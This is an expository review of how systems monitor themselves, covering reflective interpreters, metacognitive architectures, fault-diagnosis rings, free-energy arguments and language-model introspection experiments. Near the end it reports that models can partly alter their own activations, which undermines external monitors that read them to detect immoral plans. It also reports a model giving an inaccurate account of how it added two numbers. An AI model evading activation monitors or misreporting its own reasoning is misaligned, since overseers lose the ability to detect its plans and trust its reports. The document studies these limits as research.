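The tower has no top, but the computer also has G, which no level of the tower monitors. When a program at level 0 includes the sum 2 + 3, the interpreter at level 1 evaluates it by adding 2 and 3 itself. The interpreter at level 2, which runs level 1, handles that addition in the same way, as does every level above it. In a note to an earlier draft, des Rivières (1983) compares this to a dialogue by Douglas Hofstadter in which a genie passes a wish up an endless line of higher genies, and explains that "there is no top". The tower alone would not explain where the answer 5 comes from, but the computer produces it because G does the addition.

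The *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1982) acknowledges that, because the tower of interpreters is infinite, the interpreter that programs can inspect does not reveal how 3-Lisp is finite. The manual then gives a 3-Lisp program that implements the whole tower, so the language can describe a finite implementation. But running that program still requires a real interpreter, which the description does not monitor.

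Smith and des Rivières also chose to leave error handling and data storage out of the inspectable interpreter, which shows how names get their values and in what order steps occur. Des Rivières says a different interpreter could have included them. It is less clear whether the levels could go down to the hardware. He asks, without answering, whether whatever runs the machine's most basic program is just one more level or something of a different kind.

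The levels also do not check one another for mistakes unless a programmer adds a procedure to do so. Each level has complete information about the state of the level below, but otherwise it only carries out the next step. All the levels run the same code, so an error in it would occur at every level.

### Minsky's B-brain

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wanted a monitor that would intervene. In *B-Brains*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he divides a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses the outside world and acts on it. The B-brain's inputs and outputs connect only to the A-brain.

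B can be useful without any information about what A is trying to do. It might detect that A is repeating itself and make A do something else, or that A is focusing on too much detail and make A take a broader view. Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without understanding the client's profession.

The same ignorance leads to mistakes. If A is adding up a long column of numbers, B may treat the repetition as a sign that A is stuck and interrupt it. Minsky suggests that this could be why some people get bored with such tasks. Nothing in the two-part brain can detect that B is wrong to interrupt. He sees no reason to stop at two levels, since a C-brain could watch B. C might detect that B had interrupted the same sum six times, and restrain B. But nothing would monitor C, which could also make mistakes, for example by restraining B when A really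 was stuck.

One could avoid this by having A monitor B in return, but Minsky warns that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watch each other too closely. He gives no example, but B might stop A for repeating itself while A stops B for interfering, so that neither gets anything done.

### Two levels, or five

Psychologists supplied the terms that most engineers now use for such designs. Nelson and Narens (1990), who studied how people monitor their own memory, divided cognition into an object level and a meta-level, terms they took from the mathematician David Hilbert. *Monitoring* is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and *control* is the flow of commands back down. According to *Metacognition*, the meta-level also contains a model of the object level, a kind of running simulation.

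Suppose a woman is trying to remember a word. Her object level searches for it, and her meta-level registers that the word is on the tip of her tongue but not coming. The meta-level then ends the search, and she describes the thing in other words. If her meta-level is wrong, and the word would have come in another second, a two-level mind has nothing that could detect the mistake. Nelson and Narens allowed for "two or more" levels in their first principle, but their basic diagram shows two, and most engineers have built two.

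Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, reviewed computer models of cognition that record their own processing and use the record to improve. They screened more than 5,000 search results. The abstract gives 36 such architectures, but the main text counts 37, which fits the reported percentages. Twenty of the 37 (54.1 per cent) have one object level and one meta-level.

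The figures are only a rough guide to what engineers prefer. Few designers say which arrangement they use, so one of the reviewers classified the architectures. The review also leaves out systems that monitor themselves but keep no record of doing so.

In many two-level systems, the two levels work in much the same way. The MIDCA architecture goes through the same phases at both. Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding system, uses one algorithm to explain both events in a story and errors in its own reasoning. It would seem a small step to apply the algorithm again, to a record of the meta-level's work, but Nolte and colleagues say that designers of two-level systems deliberately ignore this possibility. One likely reason is that monitoring takes computing time. A third level might be worth having to check that the second saves more time than it uses, but the third would also use time, and would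 raise the same question.

SALS, described by Morgan in 2013, is the only architecture in the review with a tall stack of layers. It has five, each monitoring and controlling the one below. From lowest to highest, they handle built-in reactions, learned reactions, deliberation, reflection and "super-reflection". Nothing monitors the super-reflective layer. If a sixth layer were added to monitor it, that layer would be unmonitored instead, by the result about chains without loops.

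### One level for everything

Nearly a fifth of the architectures have no separate meta-level. According to Nolte and colleagues, the designers of these architectures typically argue that a separate module for metacognition would start a regress of modules, so one mechanism should handle both cognition and metacognition. The developers of the BICA family of architectures add that a separate module would not give a machine true metacognition, because cognition would not be applied to itself.

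*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) works out a design of this kind in more detail. The Common Model is an outline of what researchers in the field agree a human-like mind must contain. Its central component is a working memory, which holds the current situation and goals. On each cycle, a long-term memory of skills tests the contents of working memory and selects one action, which changes working memory and leads to the next cycle.

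Their proposal is that metacognition is this same cycle operating on information about the system itself. They add three sources of such information:

- Each module reports its state to working memory, for example that a search of memory has failed or that a result is uncertain.
- A memory of past episodes lets the system recall how it reached an earlier decision.
- Working memory can hold imagined situations, marked so that the system does not confuse them with the real one.

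In one example, a program is playing Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word. Its memory module produces "tripe" and marks the word as uncommon. The program then searches its memories of past games and finds none in which "tripe" was the answer, but the memory module rates the word as very familiar. The program infers that an uncommon word is probably familiar because it was the answer in an earlier game, so it discards "tripe" and looks for another word.

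Laird and colleagues do not let the program examine its long-term memories directly, so it can reason only about what reaches working memory. They accept that this rules out complete self-knowledge, but say it makes processing efficient and fits what is known about memory in the brain. The memory module indicates that "tripe" is familiar but not why. If the word were familiar from a cookery book, the program would discard a good guess, and searching its working memory further would not reveal the error. The program might detect the error when the game showed the right answer. Laird and colleagues count such feedback from the world, and comments from other people, among the ways a system learns about its own thinking.

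The design also leaves the program's current step unmonitored. The program can later revisit the episode and evaluate whether discarding "tripe" was sensible, but nothing examines the new steps as it takes them. The same is true of people who judge their own confidence by using one mechanism repeatedly.

### Meta-levels that monitor each other

Leaving the top level unmonitored is a particular weakness when a system is under attack, because an intruder who can alter a program can also alter the part that detects intruders. In *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, Kennedy and Sloman responded with a design in which the components observe and protect each other.

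In *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (2008), Kennedy describes how they tested the idea in a simulated world. A vehicle had to collect treasure, avoid ditches and recharge its energy supply, while the researchers deliberately introduced faults into the program that controlled it. In a version with two meta-levels, M1 and M2, training went as follows:

1. In a safe environment, M1 and M2 both learned which of the program's rules normally operate while the vehicle is being driven.
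2. The researchers then attacked only the driving rules. M1 and M2 took turns to repair them, and while one was making repairs, the other learned what its normal activity looked like.
3. Finally, the researchers allowed attacks on any part, including M1 and M2. Each could now compare the other's activity with what it had learned.

If a component's activity looked abnormal and the vehicle's situation was also getting unexpectedly worse, a meta-level replaced the component with a trusted backup. Kennedy reports that this worked. M1 and M2 monitor each other, so the system need not have an unmonitored top level.

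M1 and M2 still depend on the unchecked assumptions that nothing was wrong during training and that the backups are sound. Kennedy also accepts that the meta-levels will not cover everything, and says the aim is to protect the parts the system needs to survive. She adds that M2 needs a different model or method from M1's. If both used the same one, M2 would provide no grounds for questioning M1's conclusions.

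Another difficulty is that monitors can disagree. Suppose M1 reports a fault in M2, and M2 reports a fault in M1. One of them may be sound, but their reports do not show which. Kennedy's solution is to use three meta-levels, each monitoring the other two, and let the majority decide. She made this work in a small artificial world, but considers it a serious challenge for large systems, partly because each meta-level must also learn how the others normally behave when they vote.

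### Three units in a ring

Engineers had worked out decades earlier how much can be learned by having a group of parts test each other. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966), a University of Illinois report that appeared as a journal article in 1967, considers a computer made of units that can test other units. A sound unit always reports correctly whether the unit it tests is faulty, but a faulty unit may report anything.

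Their example is a ring of five units, but three are enough to show the method. A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. The result is 0 if the tester reports that the other unit is sound and 1 if it reports a fault. An *x* marks a result from a faulty tester, which could be 0 or 1.

| Faulty unit | A's report on B | B's report on C | C's report on A | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
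| A | *x* | 0 | 1 | 001, 101 |
| B | 1 | *x* | 0 | 100, 110 |
| C | 0 | 1 | *x* | 010, 011 |

No result appears in more than one row. If at most one unit is faulty, the three reports therefore always show which one, if any, even though any of the units could be faulty. In the result 101, for example, A reports a fault in B, B passes C, and C reports a fault in A. If B is sound, its report that C is sound is true. If B is faulty, C must be sound because there is at most one fault. Either way C is sound, so its report that A is faulty is true, and A's report about B is unreliable.

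If A and B are both faulty, C correctly reports a fault in A, but the other two reports could be anything, so the possible results are 001, 011, 101 and 111. A fault in A alone could also produce 001 or 101, so someone who expected at most one fault would miss the fault in B. The result 011 is worse, because it matches the row for C, and the same person would conclude that C, the only sound unit, was the faulty one.

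If all three units are faulty, they may all pass each other, which gives 000, the same result as a ring with no faults.

Preparata and colleagues prove that a system needs at least 2*t* + 1 units to identify up to *t* faulty ones. With only 2*t* units, half of the system could be faulty. If every unit passes the units it tests in its own half and reports a fault in those it tests in the other, the reports don't show which half is faulty, because faulty units may report anything. With *t* = 1, this is the disagreement between M1 and M2.

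With 2*t* + 1 units, the engineer can always find an arrangement of tests that works. The simplest is for every unit to test every other. At least *t* + 1 units are sound, and they all pass each other, so there is a loop of at least *t* + 1 units in which each passes the next. If any unit in such a loop is sound, its report on the next unit is true, so the next is sound too, and so on round the loop. The units in the loop are therefore all sound or all faulty. They cannot all be faulty, because the loop has more than *t* units and at most *t* units are faulty. The engineer can therefore rely on their reports about all the others.

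Testing every pair is unnecessary, but at least *t* other units must test each unit. Otherwise all the units that test it might be faulty, and there would be no reliable report on it. Five units can identify any two faults if each unit tests the next two around the ring, which takes ten tests. If each tests only the next one, the five reports are not always enough to identify both faults, but they are always enough to identify at least one. The engineer can then replace that unit and test again.

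Hakimi and Amin (1974) showed in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that these two conditions are enough if no two units test each other. If some units do, the conditions may not be enough. For example, suppose A tests B and C, and B tests A. This system meets both conditions for one fault, since it has three units and each is tested by another. But if A and B report faults in each other and A passes C, either A or B could be the faulty unit. C could identify which one is faulty if it tested A or B, but it tests neither.

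### Who reads the results

The three reports in the ring identify the faulty unit only once something compares them. If the designer adds a fourth unit, D, to compare them, and nothing tests D, then D is the new unmonitored top level. Even if every unit in the ring works, D may misread 101 and switch off B instead of A.

The units can read the result themselves, without a separate reader, if each sends its report to the other two. If A is faulty and sends different reports to B and C, B might read the result as 001 while C reads it as 101. Both readings are in the row for A, so B and C both identify A as faulty and can ignore it from then on. A may reach a different conclusion, but this does no harm if neither B nor C acts on it.

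When three meta-levels control one vehicle, something has to turn their votes into a single command. That might be a simple switch that follows any two that agree. The switch would be easier to build reliably than the meta-levels, and many engineers would be content to leave it unmonitored. If they wanted it monitored, the meta-levels could test it too, and a second switch could take over if the first failed. Kennedy similarly requires that whichever meta-level is coordinating the others be open to their criticism.

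A designer therefore has to leave the top level unmonitored only if she rules out loops. In Minsky's two-part brain, SALS and the 20 two-level architectures, the designers could have made a lower level monitor the top one. They chose not to, often for good reasons, since mutual monitoring takes computing time, needs extra parts and can lead to deadlock or instability.

Even with the loop closed, a designer must trust that there are no more than *t* faults, because the method works only under that condition. The test results cannot always confirm it, since three faulty units can produce the same reports as three sound ones. The assumption is most reasonable if faults are independent, as when a component wears out, and least reasonable if all the units run the same software, because one mistake in it may make them all faulty at once. Building the units in different ways, as Kennedy recommends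 for M1 and M2, can reduce this risk, but the designer's reasons for thinking that they will not all fail together have to come from outside the ring.

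## Formal arguments that some part of a system is never modelled by it (since 2012)

Some neuroscientists and physicists have argued that a finite system, whatever its design, must leave some part of itself out of its own models. An early version of this argument appears in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012). The paper is about the *free energy principle*, a mathematical account on which anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were predicting them. It is written as a conversation in which Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher.

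The physicist points out that his model of the world includes a model of another person, which includes that person's model of him, and so on. This series has to stop because his brain is a physical thing. He also models himself, the most important person in his world, and the series of his representations of his own representations must stop for the same reason, probably at a low order. He concludes that he can never conceive of what it is like to be him, because this would take "the number of recursions I can physically entertain, plus one". He admits that he says this partly to amuse.

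Suppose a woman can manage four orders of representation. While she is using all four, she cannot also represent the fourth. But she usually uses one or two, and then she can represent the next. The remark also depends on the assumption that she must represent every order separately to conceive of herself, whereas a sentence such as "This sentence has five words" refers to all of itself in one step.

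### Beliefs about beliefs

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, quote the physicist's remark and develop a mathematical version of it. Their definitions are easier to follow with an example. Imagine an unmanned submarine, with no charts, whose navigation program estimates how far below it the seabed lies. The program's memory holds the *internal* states, μ, and the sea and the seabed are the *external* states, η. Between them is a boundary, *b*, which consists of the sonar echoes that reach the submarine and the movements of its propeller. The boundary is a *Markov blanket* if the inside and the outside are independent given the boundary:

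*P*(η, μ | *b*) = *P*(η | *b*) × *P*(μ | *b*)

Someone with a full record of the echoes and the propeller's movements would learn nothing more about the seabed by reading the program's memory. The inside and the outside still affect each other, but only through the boundary.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa use "belief" for a probability distribution encoded by internal states, whether or not any thinking is involved. The numbers 40 and 2 in the program's memory might encode the belief that the seabed is 40 metres down, give or take 2. More exactly, for each state of the boundary there is a most likely internal state, which encodes the probability of each external state given that state of the boundary.

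Suppose that the submarine also contains a supervisor program with its own boundary, which receives signals from the navigation program and can send settings back. The navigation program lies outside this boundary, so the supervisor's states can encode a probability distribution over the navigation program's states. For example, they might encode that the navigation program's estimate is probably between 39 and 41 metres. This is a belief about a belief, which is how Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define metacognition. They call the settings that the supervisor sends "mental actions". The supervisor might make the navigation program rely less on sonar in muddy water, much as a person shifts attention away from an unreliable sense.

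They also use the second layer to explain the sense of agency. They quote an earlier paper's example of a fish that has beliefs about the water and the food but none about its own internal states. It seems to the fish that the water happens to carry it towards food. A second layer could encode how the fish's internal states go together with its movements, and so represent the fish as the cause of those movements. By the same reasoning, a system would have no sense of agency for the mental actions of its innermost layer, because that would require a further layer.

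### The cognitive core

A third program could have beliefs about the supervisor, a fourth about the third, and so on. Let *Q*₁(η) be layer 1's belief about the outside, *Q*₂(μ₁) layer 2's belief about the states of layer 1, and so on up to layer *n*. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define the overall belief of the innermost layer as the product of all these:

*Q*(η, μ₁, …, μₙ₋₁) = *Q*₁(η) × *Q*₂(μ₁) × *Q*₃(μ₂) × … × *Q*ₙ(μₙ₋₁)

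With three layers, this is *Q*₁(η) × *Q*₂(μ₁) × *Q*₃(μ₂). The states of layer 3, μ₃, encode a belief, but μ₃ does not appear in any of the brackets, so none of these beliefs is about layer 3. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call these innermost states the "cognitive core".

They expect the number of layers to be finite because the free energy principle favours beliefs that predict well without being too complex:

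free energy = complexity − accuracy

If a fourth layer added 3 units of complexity and only 1 unit of accuracy, free energy would rise by 2, and a system that minimises free energy would not add the layer. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa do not calculate the point at which added complexity outweighs added accuracy for any real system. They "conjecture" that there are innermost states that no higher layer can infer, although they go on to say that there will *always* be a cognitive core.

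They also think that the product could explain how many layers produce one unified experience, since it combines beliefs about the outside and about every other layer. But they define the innermost belief as this product without deriving it, and layer 3's own states encode only *Q*₃(μ₂). To form a belief about the seabed, layer 3 would also need to encode how the supervisor's states correspond to beliefs about the navigation program, and how the navigation program's states correspond to beliefs about the seabed. Each boundary may also let through only some of the information. If the navigation program's estimate is 40 metres and a fault makes the supervisor encode it as 38, layer 3 cannot independently recover the 40.

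### Whether the core follows from the layout

If there are finitely many layers, and each has beliefs only about what lies outside it, then the proof about finite chains without loops already shows that there is a core. The free energy principle adds only a reason to expect finitely many layers, and the limited size of a brain is an equally good reason. The conjecture therefore depends on whether layers are limited to beliefs about what lies outside them.

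One thing can model another without containing it, as two submarines can track each other by sonar. A drawing of nested boundaries hides this possibility and makes an unmodelled part look inevitable, because two boxes cannot each be inside the other. The equations that Sandved-Smith and Da Costa give for a two-layer system also allow influence in both directions. The supervisor's states affect the settings it sends out, which affect the navigation program, so the program receives evidence about the supervisor. For example, if the settings suddenly give less weight to sonar, the supervisor's states probably encode that sonar has become unreliable.

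The definition of a Markov blanket is also symmetrical, since swapping η and μ leaves the formula unchanged. Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2023), in *The inner screen model of consciousness*, state that when a system divides into parts with such boundaries, the parts' internal states can be read as tracking each other. If so, the layer around the core may already model the core. In Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's account, nothing models the core because they count only beliefs about what lies further out. An inward belief would create a loop, as in Kennedy's simulated vehicle, where two meta-levels monitored each other.

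None of this shows that brains have such loops. The outer layer might carry too little information about the core to count as a model of it. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa mention methods for finding nested boundaries in recordings of brain activity, and researchers could use similar recordings to look for inward beliefs. But it is not yet clear how well these methods work on systems with widely distributed parts.

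### What one part can find out about another

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) use quantum theory to prove a different result, although Sandved-Smith and Da Costa describe it as the same limitation. The proof assumes a finite system and a finite environment that interact weakly enough not to be *entangled*, so each has its own state. All information passing between them crosses a boundary that carries far fewer bits than either side contains.

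To get anything meaningful from these bits, the system needs a standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick. A physical mechanism that provides one is a *quantum reference frame*. In the submarine, it would be whatever turns echoes into metres. The theorem sets three limits:

- By using a reference frame, a system cannot determine how large that frame is, how much of the boundary it reads, or what it would do with every possible input. The same is true of any other frame the system has.
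- A system cannot determine the size or the complete behaviour of a reference frame in another system.
- If a system has two parts, neither part can determine the size or the complete behaviour of a reference frame in the other.

The proof relies on a reference frame being larger than what it reads. Fields and colleagues estimate that even a simple frame that reads *m* bits needs a number of two-state components that grows as *m*² log₂ *m*. Taken at face value, this is about 332 components for a frame that reads 10 bits, so the frame cannot read them all. For the other two limits, they cite Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of tests can determine what a sealed box does, since a box that has output 0 a thousand times might output 1 the next time.

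The argument about size seems to need the further assumption that the frame must find the answer by examining its components one by one. Writing down the number 332 takes only nine bits, so a frame that reads ten could receive the answer from elsewhere. Moore's limit also no longer applies if the tester knows enough about the box in advance. Suppose a box has one button, works without any randomness and has at most ten internal states. By the eleventh press it must be back in a state it has been in before, so ten 0s in a row show that it will always answer 0. But the tester has to learn about the limit of ten from something other than pressing the button.

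Fields and colleagues conclude that a system's models of itself can only be rough, and that in general the system cannot test them against observation. The theorem supports the first claim better than the second, because a test need not be complete. If the supervisor's model implies that the navigation estimate never changes by more than 5 metres in a second, and the estimate changes by 20, the supervisor can discover that the model is wrong without knowing everything the navigation program might do.

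They also overstate what one of their examples shows. In it, a separate switch puts a simple artificial neural network into training or working mode. They argue that the network cannot represent which mode it is in, and that sending it the switch's position would have no effect because the signal would be constant within each mode. But a signal that is always 1 in training mode and always 0 in working mode distinguishes the two, so a network that received it could respond differently in each.

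The theorem concerns what a system can learn by observation, and Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have models of themselves. A builder can even supply a complete description. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a *quine*, a program that prints its own code. The trick also works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

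A text can tell its reader how to reproduce the whole text without containing a full copy of itself, because it uses the same words once as an instruction and once as material. A finite system can therefore hold all the information needed to describe itself, including the part that does the describing. Such a description still doesn't monitor the system, because it would be the same whether the system was running well or badly.

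Fields and colleagues also prove that adding more layers cannot make a system's models complete, because the system can always receive some inputs that it cannot predict. But they do not show that any part is entirely unmodelled. If the parts of a system formed a ring of monitors, each with a rough model of the next, the theorem would still hold and there would be no cognitive core. Their result implies some opacity throughout the system, rather than the single, completely opaque part implied by Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's conjecture.

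### The innermost screen

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also say that their core is consistent with the "inner screen" model of consciousness. In this model, Ramstead and colleagues treat each boundary in the brain as a screen on which the parts on either side write information for each other to read. They suggest that conscious experience consists of information on such a screen. The brain contains many such screens, around single neurons, groups of neurons and whole regions, and most have nothing to do with experience.

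Ramstead and colleagues identify which boundaries matter by looking at what a part can do across its boundary. They argue that people experience only what they can attend to. For example, people can usually feel themselves breathing but not their heart beating. The researchers attribute this difference to people's ability to attend to the effects of breathing. Attention works by changing how strongly some neurons influence others, so the relevant boundary must belong to a part that can do this. They propose that this part consists of cells in the brainstem that regulate arousal and attention.

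Ramstead and colleagues claim that every conscious system has an innermost screen. The region behind it is so densely connected that no further boundary divides it. Since a mental action has to cross a boundary, no part of this region can perform one on another part. They infer that consciousness is "transparent", meaning that a person looks through it as she would a clean window. Confusingly, this is close to what opacity means here, because nothing in the region represents how the region works.

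The missing boundary rules out only a model from within the region. The layers outside the innermost screen still exchange information with the region behind it, so they could track that region. The region is also indivisible only at a chosen scale, because it consists of neurons, and on the same theory every neuron has its own boundary. Ramstead and colleagues say only that there is at least one such region, and if there were two, each might model the other.

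They recognise that their innermost region resembles a homunculus, and ask why it, rather than the whole person, should not be the conscious subject. They reply that such a region could arise only within a set of nested screens, but this doesn't explain why the experience belongs to the person. Fields, Albarracin and colleagues (2025) return to the problem in *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* They accept the usual objection to a homunculus, so they look for a design in which the whole agent has the experience, using the same concepts and the same boundary to imagine as to perceive.

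### Modelling the core a moment later

Even if nothing models the core now, something might model it later, just as Laird and colleagues' Wordle program can revisit an earlier step. For example, if the submarine's supervisor logs its settings, the innermost program can read the log and form a belief about the changes the supervisor made a minute ago.

At every moment, a system may leave some part of itself unmodelled, even if it models every part at some time. Similarly, a café may always have an empty seat although no seat is always empty. If there are no loops, the arguments for a core support the claim that some part is unmodelled at every moment, but more is needed to show that some part is never modelled. In Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's account, beliefs are about the whole course of events over a period rather than single instants, so the core would remain unmodelled for as long as the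 arrangement of boundaries lasted. But Ramstead and colleagues note that boundaries can move, and a later arrangement could include a belief about the earlier core.

Ramstead and colleagues describe something like the log. In their account, the innermost level cannot store memories on its own screen, so it has to act on the levels around it and later read the results. Such a record would leave a lot out, because a boundary carries much less information than lies behind it. People also seem to find it easier to reflect afterwards. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin observe that musicians and athletes can marvel at their own performance once it is over, but spoil it if they try to do this while performing.

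*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) argues that a living thing is a process that helps to produce itself, and that this separates its representation of itself from what is represented. If the two were identical, it might seem that there was no representation at all. The separation makes it possible for a later stage of an organism to represent an earlier one, but it does not show that any particular organism does.

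Other recent work uses a loop instead of a stack. In *A beautiful loop* (2025), Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria propose that layers of the brain share their beliefs back through the whole system, so that its model of the world comes to include the fact that the model exists. They also propose a "hyper-model" that controls how much weight every layer receives. The hyper-model is the system's core unless the shared beliefs include beliefs about it, in which case the system need not have a core. *Awareness of being*, a 2026 model of mindfulness and mind-wandering, suggests that attention to one's own current mode of thinking might be one ingredient of such a loop, but calls the connection speculative.

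## Language models that monitor themselves (2022–2026)

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes new text one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, will say how sure they are of an answer or explain how they reached it. Researchers want to know whether these statements come from any monitoring. The designers of 3-Lisp could say which part of their system ran which other part, but nobody designs the inside of a language model in that detail. Researchers therefore have to experiment, as psychologists do with people, although they can also read and change every number in the model.

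Some developers add a second model to monitor the one that performs the task. In some studies, a single network both answers questions and reports on itself.

### A second model that watches the first

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, built a system on Nelson and Narens's plan of an object level and a meta-level. One language model, the solver, works through a mathematics problem in writing. Another, the monitor, supervises it in three stages:

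1. The monitor lists what the problem gives, what the solver must find and what constraints apply. It also rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, and this rating determines how many steps the solver may take.
2. As the solver writes, a simple counter tracks words such as "assume", which are common in derivations, and "wait", which is common when the solver changes its approach. If such words become too frequent, or too long passes without a check, the monitor reads the latest passage. If it finds an error, the system inserts the monitor's advice into the solver's text.
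3. When the solver runs out of steps, the system makes it stop and give its best answer.

With a solver of 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), average accuracy on three sets of problems rose from 84.0 to 85.7 per cent. The solver also generated about a third fewer tokens, 3,831 per problem instead of 5,691.

No part of the published procedure checks the monitor. If the monitor rates a hard problem as easy, the solver gets too few steps and must stop early, and no later stage reviews the rating. If the monitor gives bad advice, the solver may not follow it but cannot correct the monitor. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, note that Nelson and Narens's scheme is asymmetrical in this way, because the meta-level has a model of the object level but not the reverse. The monitor also depends on the counter, so an error in a passage with few of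 the listed words may go unexamined until the next routine check.

Many systems lack even one such level. An AI *agent* is usually a language model in a loop, which uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, argue that monitoring a whole run requires a layer above this loop, which current frameworks usually leave out. Agents may review a single answer and try again, but this does not show whether the run as a whole is going wrong. Upreti and colleagues add that a model can have information about its own reliability without acting on it, so an extra layer would have to control the agent as well as monitor it.

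### One network that answers and reports

A language model's network consists of layers, often several dozen. To produce a token, the layers add in turn to a shared set of numbers, called *activations*, whose final values determine which token comes next. Each layer can use, and so could monitor, only what earlier layers have computed, so the network contains no loops while it produces a single token. If any part of the network monitors another during that step, at least one monitoring part must itself be unmonitored.

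At the next step, the network processes the new token and all the earlier text, and it can also use activations stored from earlier steps. It can therefore monitor some of what it has just done, much as people reuse one mechanism to judge their own confidence. But the process that does this monitoring then becomes the new highest level of monitoring.

A system can describe itself accurately without monitoring itself. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked 502 people and two early chatbots to predict the results of American football games, and then to estimate how many of their predictions would be right. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4 per cent right on average and estimated 67.1 per cent. In a typical week its estimate was off by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for the average person. But its estimates barely changed from week to week (standard deviation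 2.2 points), while its results varied much more (12.5 points). It could have estimated its accuracy about as well by answering "two-thirds" every time, which requires no information about how it made any particular prediction.

A better test is whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider could not learn from its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such tests, with different results. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and it predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

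Even in the positive result, a model may predict its own behavior well because it uses the same learned concepts when predicting as when acting, without examining its own processing. Researchers have to inspect or change an internal state to find out whether a report depends on it.

### Reporting and steering activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, in which a person sees a signal derived from her brain activity and tries to change it. They gave models sentences in which someone describes moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they recorded the activations in one layer, measured how far these pointed in a chosen direction, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1.

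Suppose a layer had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the chosen direction was (0.6, 0.8). The score would be 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If scores above 2 got the label 1, this sentence would get the label 1. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the calculation is the same. The model saw a series of sentences with their labels and then had to label a new one.

Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best when the chosen direction separated moral from immoral sentences, fairly well with directions in which the activations varied a lot, and less well with those in which they varied little. It fell well short of an ideal observer, so Ji-An and colleagues conclude that a model can monitor only a small part of what happens inside it.

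The researchers also asked models to make their activations match a given label. Models could do this to some extent when they wrote their own sentences. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the researchers supplied the sentence. This is a problem for an external monitor that reads a model's activations to detect immoral plans, because the model might be able to change those activations.

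Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic whose own experiments are described below, doubts that the labelling task shows introspection, because the model could have learned what the sentences labelled 1 had in common without using its own activations. This seems a serious objection, since each label depends only on the sentence and the chosen direction. The objection is less natural for directions with no obvious meaning, but a model might still learn a pattern that people cannot easily describe. Giving the same sentences and labels to a different model would help test this. If that model did just as well, the first model's success could be explained without assuming that it had access to its own activations.

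Even on the more generous reading, the model labels the activations that a sentence produced, not the process that chose 0 or 1. If the researchers picked a direction involved in that choice, the model would be labeling part of its own labeling process, but a further process would have to produce the new label.

### How a model said it had added two numbers

Ji-An and colleagues recount a finding that Anthropic published in 2025 about Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, researchers traced several mechanisms working together, including one that responded to sums near 92. The model correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how it had got there, it described the method taught in school.

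Some of the model's explanations were correct. When it had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down, it reported intermediate steps that matched its computation. The difference is most likely because the model learned to explain addition from text written for people, regardless of how it learned to add. Explanations learned this way are correct when the model happens to use the method described in the text.

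The model did not report on how it produced the explanation either. If someone had asked, its answer could have had the same fault. The researchers found the mismatch because they could compare the explanation with the computation, which the model had apparently not done.

### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model noticed changes to its activations. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might plant a thought in its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a planted thought.

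A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept, and reported noticing something before it had written the word. The last condition rules out cases where the model writes about bread, for example, and infers from its own text that the idea was planted. Claude Opus 4.1, since superseded, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was planted at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials with no planted concept.

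Planting a concept might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore planted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. A model might also say it had detected a concept only because that answer let it go on to talk about the planted concept. To test this, Lindsey told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of the planted concepts.

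Most trials failed. In one, after Lindsey planted the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected what the model wrote, but not its answer about its own state.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer. When he asked about it, the model tended to respond that it had not meant to write the word. If he also planted "bread" in the activations from before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests the model checks its answers against a stored trace of what it was about to write. Altering the trace can make this check fail, and Lindsey found no sign of a further check that would detect the alteration.

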